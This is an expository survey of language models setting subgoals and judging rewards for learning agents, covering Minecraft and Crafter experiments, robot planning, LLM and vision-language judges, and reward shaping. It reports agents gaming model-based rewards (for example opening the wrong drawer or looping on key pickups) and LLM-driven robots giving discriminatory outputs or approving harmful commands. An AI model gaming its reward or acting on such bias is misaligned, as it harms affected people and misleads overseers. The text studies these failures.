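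Swapping names in the subgoals imitates a model that is wrong about the game. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) made language models wrong by changing the game itself. They removed some dependencies from Minecraft's technology tree, the chart of which items a player needs in order to get others, and added new ones, so that wikis and other writing about the game no longer matched it. An agent that follows a remembered recipe may then collect materials it doesn't need, or lack one that written recipes don't mention.

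In this altered game, only their own agent, ADAM, obtained diamonds within the step limit. The other methods got no further than raw iron, which ADAM reached 4.6 times as fast as the best of them. In the ordinary game, the best existing method also obtained diamonds, but ADAM did so 2.2 times as fast, so its lead was not entirely due to the new recipes.

ADAM also uses a language model, but treats the model's output about the recipes as a guess. Yu and Lu replace the names of the actions with letters, so the model can't use a name to identify the action that gathers wood. The agent tries an action several times, and the model suggests which items the action required. The agent then checks the suggestion by removing those items one at a time and repeating the action.

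In one of the paper's examples, the language model's plausible guess is wrong even in the ordinary game. Given an action that uses up logs and produces planks, the model infers that it requires both logs and a crafting table, because crafting usually requires a table. When the agent tries again without the table, it still gets planks, so ADAM deletes the link to the table from its chart. When the agent tries without logs, it gets no planks, so ADAM keeps the link to logs.

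The comparison measures more than the effect of reading. While ADAM is working out the rules, it can start a new test world with every item it has already found in its inventory, which an ordinary player can't do. It begins the actual task with an empty inventory, as the other methods do, but by then it has a nearly perfect chart. To isolate the effect of the remembered recipes, one would want to test the same agent in both games, with and without the chart.

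How far the other methods get also depends on which requirements change. A new requirement for the wooden pickaxe would block almost everything after it. With a new requirement for the iron pickaxe, the agent could still make wooden and stone tools and mine raw iron. An agent's best item in an altered game is therefore only a rough guide to how much of its knowledge has become useless.

### A version of Crafter that defies common sense

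*Mars* (2024) presents a version of Crafter that tests this more systematically. The game, also called Mars, keeps Crafter's 64-by-64 map, its achievements and the agent's limited view of 7 by 9 squares, but changes how familiar things relate to each other. The designers can alter the terrain, the conditions for survival and the dependencies between tasks, separately or together. They keep enough resources for every achievement to remain possible, so an agent can't fail simply because the game has become unwinnable.

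*WALL-E 2.0* (2025), which uses the same game to test an agent that learns rules from experience, gives an example in which placing a table takes two diamonds. In ordinary Crafter, players make a table from wood early on and mine diamonds near the end, because mining them takes an iron pickaxe, which has to be made at a table. If a table requires diamonds, other rules must change too, so that players can get diamonds without a table. Collecting diamonds, which a language model would normally leave until last, might then be the best first goal.

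Suppose that ELLM's language model sets the goals in this world. The captioner reports trees and grass, and the model suggests chopping a tree and placing a table. The agent can chop the tree, and it earns a bonus for doing so. It can't place a table until it has two diamonds, so its attempts earn nothing. The agent doesn't come to harm, but the bonuses keep leading it towards wood, and ELLM's prompt doesn't include the failure to place the table. A Voyager-style agent would at least receive an error message naming the missing diamonds, if the designers had written one. A SayCan-style affordance function trained in the altered world would give the table a low value, but couldn't suggest looking for diamonds.

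People would also have trouble in the altered Crafter. In the experiments that Du and colleagues cite, researchers had removed the meaningful cues, so the players had no useful expectations. The altered Crafter keeps the cues, but they lead to the wrong expectations, as the swapped names do in SCOPE. A person who has had to use two diamonds to make a table will probably start to doubt the other rules too. Whether an agent does the same depends on whether its designers let the result reach the model.

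### Remembering a game and understanding it

A language model can suggest a good goal for two reasons. It may be drawing on guides, wikis and forums about Minecraft in its training data, including the exact recipes. Or it may be applying general knowledge, for example that tools need materials and harder tools can cut harder materials. The difference matters for whether designers still have to specify the goals, because recalled facts about Minecraft are useful in Minecraft and its imitations, whereas general knowledge would carry over to a task that nobody has described.

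Some of the mistakes suggest whether a proposal came from recall of a game or from general knowledge. GPT-4 proposed a copper sword, which Minecraft didn't have at the time. Perfect recall of the game's items would have ruled that out, but the proposal follows naturally from the general idea that people make swords from metals. In ELLM, Codex suggested placing lava, which is impossible in Crafter. Minecraft players can pour lava from a bucket, so the suggestion may have come from text about that game.

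DLLM allows a more systematic comparison because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 in both Minecraft and Crafter. In Minecraft, 0.5 per cent of GPT-4's goals were impossible under any circumstances, compared with 10.8 per cent in Crafter. The share of goals whose conditions weren't met at the time was 7.7 per cent in Minecraft and 38.8 per cent in Crafter. Liu and colleagues point out that the training data contain abundant information about Minecraft, and a twentyfold difference in impossible goals is what one would expect if the model relied heavily on it.

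There are other possible explanations. Minecraft has more than 379 recipes, so a goal chosen carelessly is more likely to be possible there than in Crafter, with its 22 achievements. People judged 5,120 goals in Minecraft, while a script judged those in Crafter, and the two may not have been equally strict. The prompts differed too, and the one for Minecraft stated that the final goal was a diamond. The comparison is suggestive, but a better one would use the same game under different names and rules. Four changes would be enough to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart:

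| Change to the game | Invented example | If the model relies on memory | If it relies on good sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules, other ordinary words | A pickaxe becomes a "rock breaker" | Worse, unless it recognises the game | About as good |
| Same rules, meaningless words | A pickaxe becomes a "dax" | Much worse | Much worse |
| New rules that make sense | A pickaxe also needs a cord to tie the head on | Misled | Partly right |
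| New rules that make no sense | A table costs two diamonds | Misled | Misled |

The first and third rows are the informative ones because the two predictions differ there. In the other two, a poor result would show that the model depends on something familiar, but not what. Researchers could also run each version with a correct manual in the prompt. If the agent recovers, it had lacked the facts, and if it doesn't, it has trouble planning or carrying out the plan, as GPT-4 alone may have had in Crafter.

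None of the experiments described here covers the whole table. The altered Crafter example, with its diamond table, belongs in the last row. ADAM's test changed the recipes and hid the action names at the same time. SCOPE changed names only in the subgoals and left the game unchanged.

The third row would be the easiest to add, since it requires only a few edited recipes and someone to judge whether they are plausible. It would also be closest to what a designer faces with a new machine or an unfamiliar kitchen, where most things work as expected and a few don't.

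## What errors do goals proposed by a language model have in common?

A language model's suggestions fail when researchers change a game's recipes, because what the model learned from its training text no longer applies. They also fail in ordinary games and kitchens. If the model leaves out a necessary goal, the agent gets no encouragement to learn it. The agent also wastes time on suggested goals that are impossible or that it isn't ready for. Some models keep suggesting the same few easy goals, so the agent learns little else. A suggestion that suits most households may also be wrong for the person the robot is serving.

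### The missing wood pickaxe

A Crafter player needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, and needs stone for better tools. Making the pickaxe takes four steps: chop a tree, build a crafting table, chop another tree, and make the pickaxe at the table. Codex, the model that set ELLM's goals in Crafter, never suggested making one, so an ELLM agent that made a pickaxe by accident would have earned no bonus and had no reason to make another. Du and colleagues point out that an omission like this can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill.

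The omission was probably not the only obstacle. Making a wood sword takes the same four steps, and many agents rarely or never made one during pretraining because it has many prerequisites. When the only reward for mining stone came at the end, agents failed whether or not their earlier goals had come from a language model.

A missing goal is harder to notice than a bad one because it isn't in the model's output. A researcher can find bad suggestions by reading the output and marking the ones that make no sense. Figures such as ELLM's 64.9 per cent of good suggestions are calculated this way, by dividing the number of good suggestions by the total. A missing goal, such as the wood pickaxe, is counted in neither number. To find missing goals, the researcher needs a separate list of the goals that matter, such as Crafter's 22 achievements. In an unfamiliar environment somebody would have to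 write that list, and a designer who could do so would need the model less.

ELLM sometimes gave the agent a bonus just for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, so its log could list "mine stone" as a success even though the agent had collected no stone.

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) reports an experiment that filled such a gap. The agent handles customer complaints and has 20 turns to ask questions or offer solutions. GPT-4o first lists the likely causes of the problem and gives each a probability, which the agent revises as the customer replies. The agent often succeeded, but sometimes the list omitted the true cause. In a second version, the researchers made sure the list included it, but they told GPT-4o only that it was one possibility and left the model to assign its probability. This version did far better than the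 other language-model agents in the comparison.

The standard rule for revising probabilities shows why the gap matters so much:

P(cause | replies) ∝ P(replies | cause) · P(cause)

If a cause isn't on the list, P(cause) is 0, and the product stays 0 whatever the customer says. Suppose a laptop won't start because of a loose memory card, but the list contains only a flat battery, at 60 per cent, and a faulty charger, at 40 per cent. When the agent rules out the battery, it raises the probability of a faulty charger to 100 per cent and becomes certain of the wrong cause.

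Du and colleagues didn't count omissions separately for each model. A current model would very probably name the wood pickaxe, a basic Minecraft tool. But GPT-4o, which is much stronger than Codex, still left out some of the true causes. Even a goal named in the prompt may not be proposed in time, as happened with the diamond in the version of SGRL without priorities.

### Impossible and premature goals

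An invented goal, such as the copper sword that GPT-4 proposed in Voyager, is easier to notice than an omission because the game rejects it. Such a goal does limited harm in Voyager and ELLM, though it may displace a useful one.

The prompt can affect how often a model suggests impossible goals. When Du and colleagues described Crafter as "Minecraft-like" and gave fewer examples, the share of impossible suggestions rose from 5.0 to 24.5 per cent. The description may have led Codex to suggest things that exist only in Minecraft, but having fewer examples could have had the same effect.

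Other goals are possible but proposed too early, such as making a crafting table before the agent has any wood. The model may lack the information that a table requires wood, or it may have that information but fail to account for the agent's empty inventory. The first mistake calls for better information about the game, while the second may call for a clearer description of the agent's situation or a model that makes better use of the existing description.

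The evidence on whether stronger models make fewer of these errors is mixed. In DLLM, GPT-4 suggested more impossible goals and more premature ones than GPT-3.5 did. In the tests of Gemini Robotics 1.5, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the orchestrator cut planning failures by almost two-thirds, but the developers had optimised the orchestrator for physical tasks.

### Planning and execution in MineNPC-Task

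A subtask can fail because the agent carried out a sensible step badly, so a failure doesn't prove that the plan was wrong. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recorded enough detail to roughly separate planning errors from execution errors. Eight experienced Minecraft players made requests of a companion controlled by GPT-4o, such as collecting 20 oak logs. The model breaks each request into a few subtasks and notes which ones depend on others. If a detail is missing, it can ask the player one question. It then writes code for each subtask, and a separate check compares the companion's inventory, position and surroundings before and after.

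The players made 44 requests, which led to 216 subtasks. Of these, 71 failed, or 33 per cent:

| Recorded problem | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code or execution | 24 | The amount of cobblestone needed is not a number |
| Inventory or tools | 10 | The agent lacks a tool or uses the wrong one |
| Context | 7 | The meaning of the request is unclear |
| Reference | 6 | The player mentions "the block I'm looking at" |
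| Navigation | 5 | The destination moves or is poorly defined |
| Outside the listed types | 19 | – |

Mohan Doss and colleagues don't assign causes, so dividing the failures into planning and execution errors requires interpretation. The 29 code and navigation failures look mostly like execution errors. In another 13, the agent seems to have misunderstood what the player meant. The 10 inventory failures come closest to missed preconditions, since a good plan would have the agent fetch the right tool first. Even if these and all 19 unlisted failures were planning errors, planning errors would not outnumber execution errors. The 33 per cent failure rate is therefore much higher than the rate at which GPT-4o chose a bad subgoal.

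A failure rate of one in three is still high for a plan with several steps. Each request led to about five subtasks on average. If each subtask independently had a 67 per cent chance of success, only about one request in seven would finish without a failure. But most players got what they wanted after one or more attempts. Five of the eight completed a task that had previously failed, for example by simplifying it or giving exact coordinates. The players thus supplied some of the specification while the agent was running. The experiment used only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether newer models would need less help.

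### The goals that people and models choose

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied which goals people and models choose when nobody sets one for them. Their game has six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in an order the player has to discover. Some recipes contain clues to others. On each turn, the player chooses a potion, tries a sequence of ingredients, and finds out whether it was correct. After 144 turns, the player takes a surprise test on all the potions. The 175 human players got no extra payment for learning the recipes. Five models played a text version 50 times each: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, and Centaur, which its developers had trained on psychology experiments.

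The researchers measured the variety of a player's goals by their entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

Here p₁ to p₆ are the shares of turns the player spends on each potion. A player who always chooses the same potion scores 0, and one who chooses all six equally often scores ln 6 (about 1.79). Spending half the turns on one potion and dividing the rest equally among the others gives 1.50. People averaged 1.67, so they spread their attempts quite evenly. Most of the models scored lower, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose choices were otherwise the most like people's.

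GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the easier two-ingredient potions more often than people did, and were more likely to choose the same potion twice in a row. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the 144 turns because they found a recipe that worked and kept using it. They did worse on the surprise test, where people got 64 per cent of the recipes right. An agent that took its goals from either model could succeed often while learning few skills.

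Separate runs of the same model also produced similar goals, whereas people's goals varied widely. If fifty agents all got their goals from one model, they might explore little more than a single agent would. The models differed from one another, so a mixture of models would probably add more variety than further runs of the same one. Several models tended to choose whichever potion came first in the list, while Qwen3 32B tended to choose later ones, so the order in which a designer lists the options can affect the goal.

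The differences from people mostly remained when Molinaro and colleagues had models reason step by step, told them to act as the human participants, or replaced the potions with invented words. They also remained when GPT-5.4 played the same on-screen game as people. The main exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did almost perfectly on the potions it had practised and, with step-by-step reasoning, repeated goals less often than people did. Language models can therefore avoid this narrowness, though several strong models still showed it in 2026.

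A game with six potions is much simpler than Minecraft, and the main experiments ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Voyager and ELLM also don't rely entirely on the model for variety, and the potion game results suggest that Voyager's instructions and ELLM's filter for repeated goals are important.

### Giving up on a difficult route

An agent can also explore too little because it abandons a good option after a few failures. Arumugam and Griffiths tested this in a version of RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem, shortened to three positions. The agent starts at the downstream end and has six moves per episode. Swimming downstream from there always gives a reward of 0.005. An attempt to swim upstream moves the agent forward 35 per cent of the time and back 5 per cent of the time, but the reward at the far end is 1.

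With these probabilities, an agent that keeps swimming upstream reaches the far end in more than half of its episodes. Six moves downstream earn only 0.03 in total. But 42 per cent of the time, the first two attempts to swim upstream both fail, so an agent that judges by early results can easily make the wrong choice.

Reflexion, which uses a language model to write advice for later episodes, stopped trying after failed attempts and took the small reward. In-context reinforcement learning, which puts earlier episodes into the prompt, found the best strategy in just over a quarter of 40 trials and took the small reward in 60 per cent. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model that reasons at greater length, had little effect on Reflexion and made the other agent perform worse. Both agents choose actions rather than subgoals, so the evidence is indirect, but a model with the same tendency could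 also stop proposing a worthwhile goal after a few failures.

Arumugam and Griffiths then used language models to carry out the steps of posterior sampling, an existing exploration method. The agent keeps a written account of its knowledge of the environment and the remaining uncertainty. Before each episode, one model writes a specific guess that fits this account, such as that swimming upstream usually works. Another model chooses actions as if the guess were true, and a third updates the account afterwards. With this method, the agent keeps trying a route as long as it might still turn out to be good.

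With GPT-4o, this agent failed on the river because the model had trouble keeping such a detailed account up to date. With o1-mini, the agent did about as well as a conventional program using the same method, but it had trouble planning again on a longer river. The stronger model helped here because the researchers had already supplied an exploration strategy.

### Whose common sense?

Some of the language model's errors in Housekeep, such as accepting the living-room table as a place for the vase, are reasonable. The benchmark's answers came from a crowd of people, so an "error" means only that the model's answer differed from theirs.

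The model recognised the fewest correct placements, only half of them, in the task with a golf ball, a helmet, an electric heater, a pack of Pepsi cans and some fruit snacks. Households keep such things in many different places. The model did better where the objects included a mustard bottle and herring fillets, which leave less room for disagreement. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the accuracy figures partly measure how much people agree on where the objects belong.

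The model's answers reflect the people who wrote its training text, and the benchmark's answers reflect the people surveyed. Neither group includes the person who lives in the house. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) notes that some blind people arrange their belongings carefully so that they can find them. A robot that moved everything to where most people keep it could make such a home harder to use. A stronger model might agree with the survey respondents more often, but it would still have to find out how this person wants things arranged.

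### How robots treat different people

The conventions in a model's training text include prejudices, and a robot can act on them. Azeem and colleagues tested this with SayCan's method of scoring a fixed list of options. In one prompt, an office-cleaning robot has to predict whether a room is clean, acceptable or dirty. The researchers inserted a description of the occupant, such as "a child" or "an Australian person", and calculated the probability the model gave each option. They assumed the robot could carry out every option equally well, which removes the affordance function from SayCan's formula.

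They tested Mistral 7B and a version of GPT-3.5 closely related to the model that judged the placements in Housekeep. The table gives examples of the descriptions that led to each response:

| Response | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The person's room will be dirty | Gypsy, ADHD, child, teenager | Black |
| The person deserves little trust as a co-worker | Gypsy, blind, mute, paralysed | Black, Brown, mute, nonspeaking |
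| The person is a high security risk | Iraqi (about 50% probability) | Palestinian, Muslim, Middle Eastern |
| The person would want the robot to stay far away | Autistic | Jewish, atheist |

GPT-3.5 usually gave the harmful option a probability close to zero, but for certain groups the probability was close to one. It predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" person. The two words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur, so the difference must come from how writers have used the words.

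Some results disadvantaged groups that do not usually face discrimination. In setting priorities for a rescue robot, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to people described as white or able-bodied, among others. An affordance function would not correct any of these responses, because it estimates what the robot can do, and a robot can stand close to one person as easily as to another.

The researchers also tested whether models would accept freely worded harmful requests. Some models approved dangerous or unlawful instructions, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. Lindahl (2025) reports that every model in the study, later published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. In these cases a person proposes the harmful goal and the model fails to reject it, so a system that lets people make any request needs to check their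 goals as well as the model's.

The discrimination tests measured probabilities rather than the behaviour of a physical robot. Azeem and colleagues also deliberately included personal characteristics, even where they were irrelevant to the task. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are several generations old, so the table can't be used to estimate how often current robots would discriminate. It does show that a robot can discriminate without anyone writing a discriminatory rule, if its designers let personal details into the prompt.

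The consequences of bias would last longer in a system like ELLM than in SayCan. In SayCan, a biased score affects the choice of the next step, and designers can replace the language model without retraining the robot's skills. In ELLM, the agent would earn rewards for acting on the bias and could keep acting on it after training, when it no longer uses the language model. Du and colleagues warn that anyone who uses a language model to generate rewards needs to understand and reduce these effects, particularly outside a simulator.

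## Who decides that a subgoal has been reached, and what does the agent then learn to do?

An ELLM agent earns a bonus for acting on a suggestion, so something has to check whether it did. A simulator can check some goals exactly, but many goals that a language model can describe don't match any variable in the simulator. Any other test can produce false positives, where it reports a success that didn't happen, and false negatives, where it misses one that did.

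### Captions that share words

ELLM's learned captioner, trained on human and synthetic descriptions, writes sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood" instead of repeating the action's name. These sentences resemble short goals less closely than action names do, so Du and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

With this captioner, the program missed 11 per cent of achievements on average, but it missed "chop grass" every time. The people who wrote the training descriptions had mentioned the sapling that results from chopping grass rather than the chopping. These descriptions were correct, but their vectors were too far from the goal's vector.

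The program also rewarded achievements that hadn't happened, often because two descriptions shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". When the agent chopped a tree, for example, the program would very probably have credited it with "chop grass" as well. An agent with the goal "chop grass" would therefore get a bonus for chopping trees but none for chopping grass. These estimates come from recordings of an expert agent, with 27 to 100 examples of each achievement.

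Exploration suffered only moderately, perhaps because the simulator still did part of the checking. Du and colleagues captioned only those actions that the simulator had registered as successful, so a failed attempt could not earn a bonus. Besides the images, the captioner received the inventory and a list of the objects in view. A robot would have neither the simulator's record of success nor this extra information.

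### A language model as judge

When Wang and colleagues removed the second instance of GPT-4, which judges whether Voyager has completed a task, the agent found 73 per cent fewer items, or about 17 instead of 63. That instance also writes advice for the next attempt, so the drop does not measure the effect of its verdicts alone.

GPT-4's verdicts could be wrong even though Voyager's designers had excluded tasks that it couldn't check. Spiders drop string when they die, but GPT-4 sometimes failed to treat string in the inventory as evidence that the character had killed one. A false negative like this can make Voyager waste up to four rounds of work and discard a working program. A false positive would add a faulty program to the skill library under a description of what it was supposed to do, and later programs could then call it.

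A model's judgement is most useful when there are too many goals to write tests for. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, an agent that sets its own goals in a text-only kitchen. After each episode, ChatGPT lists up to ten things the agent achieved, and a separate prompt checks each one. In 10,000 episodes, this produced about 9,000 different descriptions, including "cook two red ingredients" and "waste food".

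Colas and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 100 recordings, 56 successes and 44 failures. The judge rejected 9 per cent of the successes and accepted 9 per cent of the failures, so about 93 per cent of the recordings it accepted were successes.

The same judge's positive verdicts would be far less reliable for an agent that rarely succeeds. Suppose the agent reaches its goal in 100 of 10,000 attempts. The judge would accept 91 of the 100 successes, but also 891 of the 9,900 failures, so only about one positive verdict in eleven would be right. Early successes are rare in long tasks with a sparse reward. LMA3 partly avoids this problem because many of the goals it checks are ones ChatGPT has already identified as achieved.

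LMA3 has a different weakness. For each goal, the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that the judge has accepted. If the judge wrongly accepts a sequence that stops too early, that sequence can replace a longer one that works. A single mistake can therefore do lasting damage, even if the judge's error rate is low.

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, tested language models as judges on a key-and-door room much like DoorKey. Their proposed method, CALM, would have a language model divide the task into subgoals and pay the agent a bonus for reaching each one. They gave several models 256 single moves and compared the answers with a person's, but didn't train any agents. In 171 of the moves the agent picked up the key or unlocked the door, and in the other 85 it did neither. In one version the prompt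 named these two subgoals, and in another the model had to come up with its own.

| Model, shown the full game screen | Named subgoals: missed | Named subgoals: false positives | Own subgoals: missed | Own subgoals: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 4% | 4% | 78% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 39% | 12% | 15% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27% | 45% | 24% | 61% |

Llama 3 was cautious when the prompt named the subgoals and accepted almost everything when it didn't. Some of the false positives in the last column are debatable, because the models often listed other subgoals, such as going to the key. A move that achieved one of those counted as an error because the person considered only the two official subgoals.

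Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that the models are effective judges, based partly on the F1 score. This score combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the model detects. Llama's F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.82 when it chose its own subgoals, although its false positives rose from 3 to 66. The score doesn't count correct rejections, and two-thirds of the test moves were real achievements. When an agent is still exploring at random, nearly every move achieves nothing, so false positives would matter much more. The models are small by current standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

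### Three people and a video

Ahn and colleagues judged SayCan's skills by a majority vote of three people, which removes many individual mistakes. If each rater independently got 10 per cent of the videos wrong, the majority would be wrong on 2.8 per cent of them (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The vote helps much less when the raters make the same mistake, for example because the robot's arm hides the object.

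People can judge a new skill without anyone programming a test for it, but somebody has to watch each attempt. This was feasible for SayCan because people judged short skills, which the robot could reuse in many plans. ELLM, by contrast, checks the agent's action at each of 5 million steps.

### Which mistakes do more harm?

When designers make the test for a subgoal stricter, it usually rewards fewer failures but misses more successes. Making it more lenient usually has the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) compares the effects of these two mistakes by giving an agent the correct reward but flipping some of the signals at random. Learning suffered much more when failures earned a reward than when successes went unrewarded.

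Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, came to the same conclusion about vision-language models, which process both images and text. Like ELLM, the reward models in their experiments convert an instruction and the agent's behaviour into vectors and compare them. This comparison can rate "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" as similar, although they lead to very different states. It can also reward an agent for only picking up a tool when the instruction was to pick it up and then fix a machine. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

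The controlled part of the study started with a perfect test for each subgoal. One version removed the reward from a share of the subgoals. Another kept all of these rewards and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at a share of the locations on the map. Adding rewards lowered the final score more than removing them, but the comparison isn't even, because 20 per cent of the locations is a much larger number than 20 per cent of the subgoals.

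They also trained agents with real vision-language rewards in three environments:

| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the task's own reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR, which adds a reward for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, which compares single images with the instruction | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, a variant of ELLM with expert instructions | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
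| ELLM- with DEIR and a stricter reward | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Adding the instruction rewards made agents perform worse than plain PPO in every environment, though only slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Human experts had written the instructions, so bad goals can't explain this. The result applies only indirectly to the original ELLM, because it checks goals with text from the simulator rather than with images.

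The stricter reward in the last row is

r = max(b − f, 0),

where b is 1 if the similarity exceeds a high threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of recent steps on which the same instruction appeared to be fulfilled. The agent can collect it only once per instruction. If the model detects "climb the ladder" on 60 per cent of steps, whatever the agent is doing, the reward for climbing falls to 0.4. Together with the novelty reward, this helped a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter, the combination still scored below PPO without any instructions.

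Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to the agent's expectations. An agent rewarded for an instruction it hasn't carried out overestimates its progress and has to go back and do the step later. They acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the effect, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help exploration.

Another reason is that agents learn whatever behaviour earns reward. If a test randomly misses 11 per cent of successes, reaching the goal still earns 89 per cent of the full bonus on average, so the agent still learns to reach it. But if the test accepts some easy, useless behaviour, the agent will tend to find that behaviour and repeat it. This argument holds only for random misses, because a test that misses the same goal every time, as ELLM's learned captioner did with "chop grass", completely removes the incentive to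 reach it.

Recent models can also produce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) uses a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to label videos of robot attempts. When the model had to answer yes or no, it labelled too many failed attempts as successes. The system therefore accepts an attempt only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, a threshold that substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

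*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the rewards a model gives with what the robot achieves. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, training failed mainly because the robot learned behaviour that looked like progress without completing the task. When the paper's own specialised model failed, it was more often because its rewards were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. All the models tended to miss brief events and to give partial credit when, for example, an object was only close to its target.

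### The wrong drawer

A higher success rate after training does not rule out this problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's exact measure of whether the task was complete. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real robot without further training.

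| Reward in training | Middle drawer opened, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Middle drawer opened, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Exact measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with redrawn scenes | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer raised the success rate, but it raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by about as much. This was hard to predict from its overall accuracy. Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure involved opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because little happened in most failed attempts, which made them easy to tell from successes.

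Robometer's published training method also ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In the drawer task, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 73 per cent of the successful episodes and in 89 per cent of the episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues explain the parallel rise with a standard result about training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Each outcome's new share is proportional to its old share times e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of that constraint. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose that successes score 0.60, wrong drawers 0.55 and other failures 0.20, and that β is 0.5. Starting from the simulated robot's original shares, successes would rise from 17 to 28 per cent and wrong drawers from 14 to 21, while other failures would fall from 69 to 51. An error can therefore become more common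 even when it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces.

The rule also predicts where the problem will occur. In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

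For the last row of the table, the researchers redrew each video, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing. The correction needs no human labels, but it requires identifying the object the instruction refers to and redrawing the scene, which is much easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

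A judge that works well at first may also become less reliable as the agent improves. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) points out that the remaining failures can be harder for an unchanged judge to detect. The paper recommends testing the judge on those failures and reporting how often they occur.

### Picking up the same key again and again

A perfect test can also teach the wrong behaviour if the agent can pass it repeatedly. Suppose a designer gives 0.2 for every time the agent picks up the key, and 1 for reaching the exit. If the agent can drop the key, it can pick it up again every two steps. Reinforcement learning usually values later rewards less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth

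0.2 · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 10.

The exit is worth at most 1, and six pickups are worth more than that, so the best policy under these rewards is to stay by the key and keep picking it up. A limit of 100 steps per episode would lower the value of this loop to about 6.4, which is still more than the exit is worth.

ELLM's filter against repeated goals prevents such loops, and without it agents fell back on a few easy goals. But the filter also discourages useful repetition. One later test task in Crafter was to chop four trees in a row. Du and colleagues expected pretrained agents to have little practice at this because only the first tree had earned a bonus.

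A bonus that the agent can collect only once can still teach it to take an unnecessary detour. Suppose the door is already open and the exit is 10 steps away. Going straight to the exit is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. If the agent fetches the key first, it collects a bonus of 0.2 after 5 steps and reaches the exit after 20. That route is worth 0.2 · 0.99⁵ + 0.99²⁰, or 1.01, so the best policy is to fetch the key even though the door is open.

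### A bonus the agent has to give back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99 · 0.2 − 0 = 0.198. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.2, which is −0.198 when discounted back to the time of the pickup. The total reward for the cycle is therefore 0.198 − 0.198 = 0, however often the agent repeats it.

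The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of each episode, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Extra rewards of this form therefore can't change which policy is best. In the example with the open door, the detour for the key is worth only 0.82, and the direct route is better again. The agent still gets a signal as soon as it picks up the key, which helps it learn.

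Most of the systems described so far don't use this form. CALM, for instance, would add 1 to the reward each time the model marks a subgoal as reached, and Pignatelli and colleagues note that such a bonus can change the best policy. Their agent can't drop the key and pick it up again for a second bonus, but it could repeat a move that the model wrongly labels as a pickup. The models in their tests always give the same output for the same prompt, so the agent would get the bonus every time.

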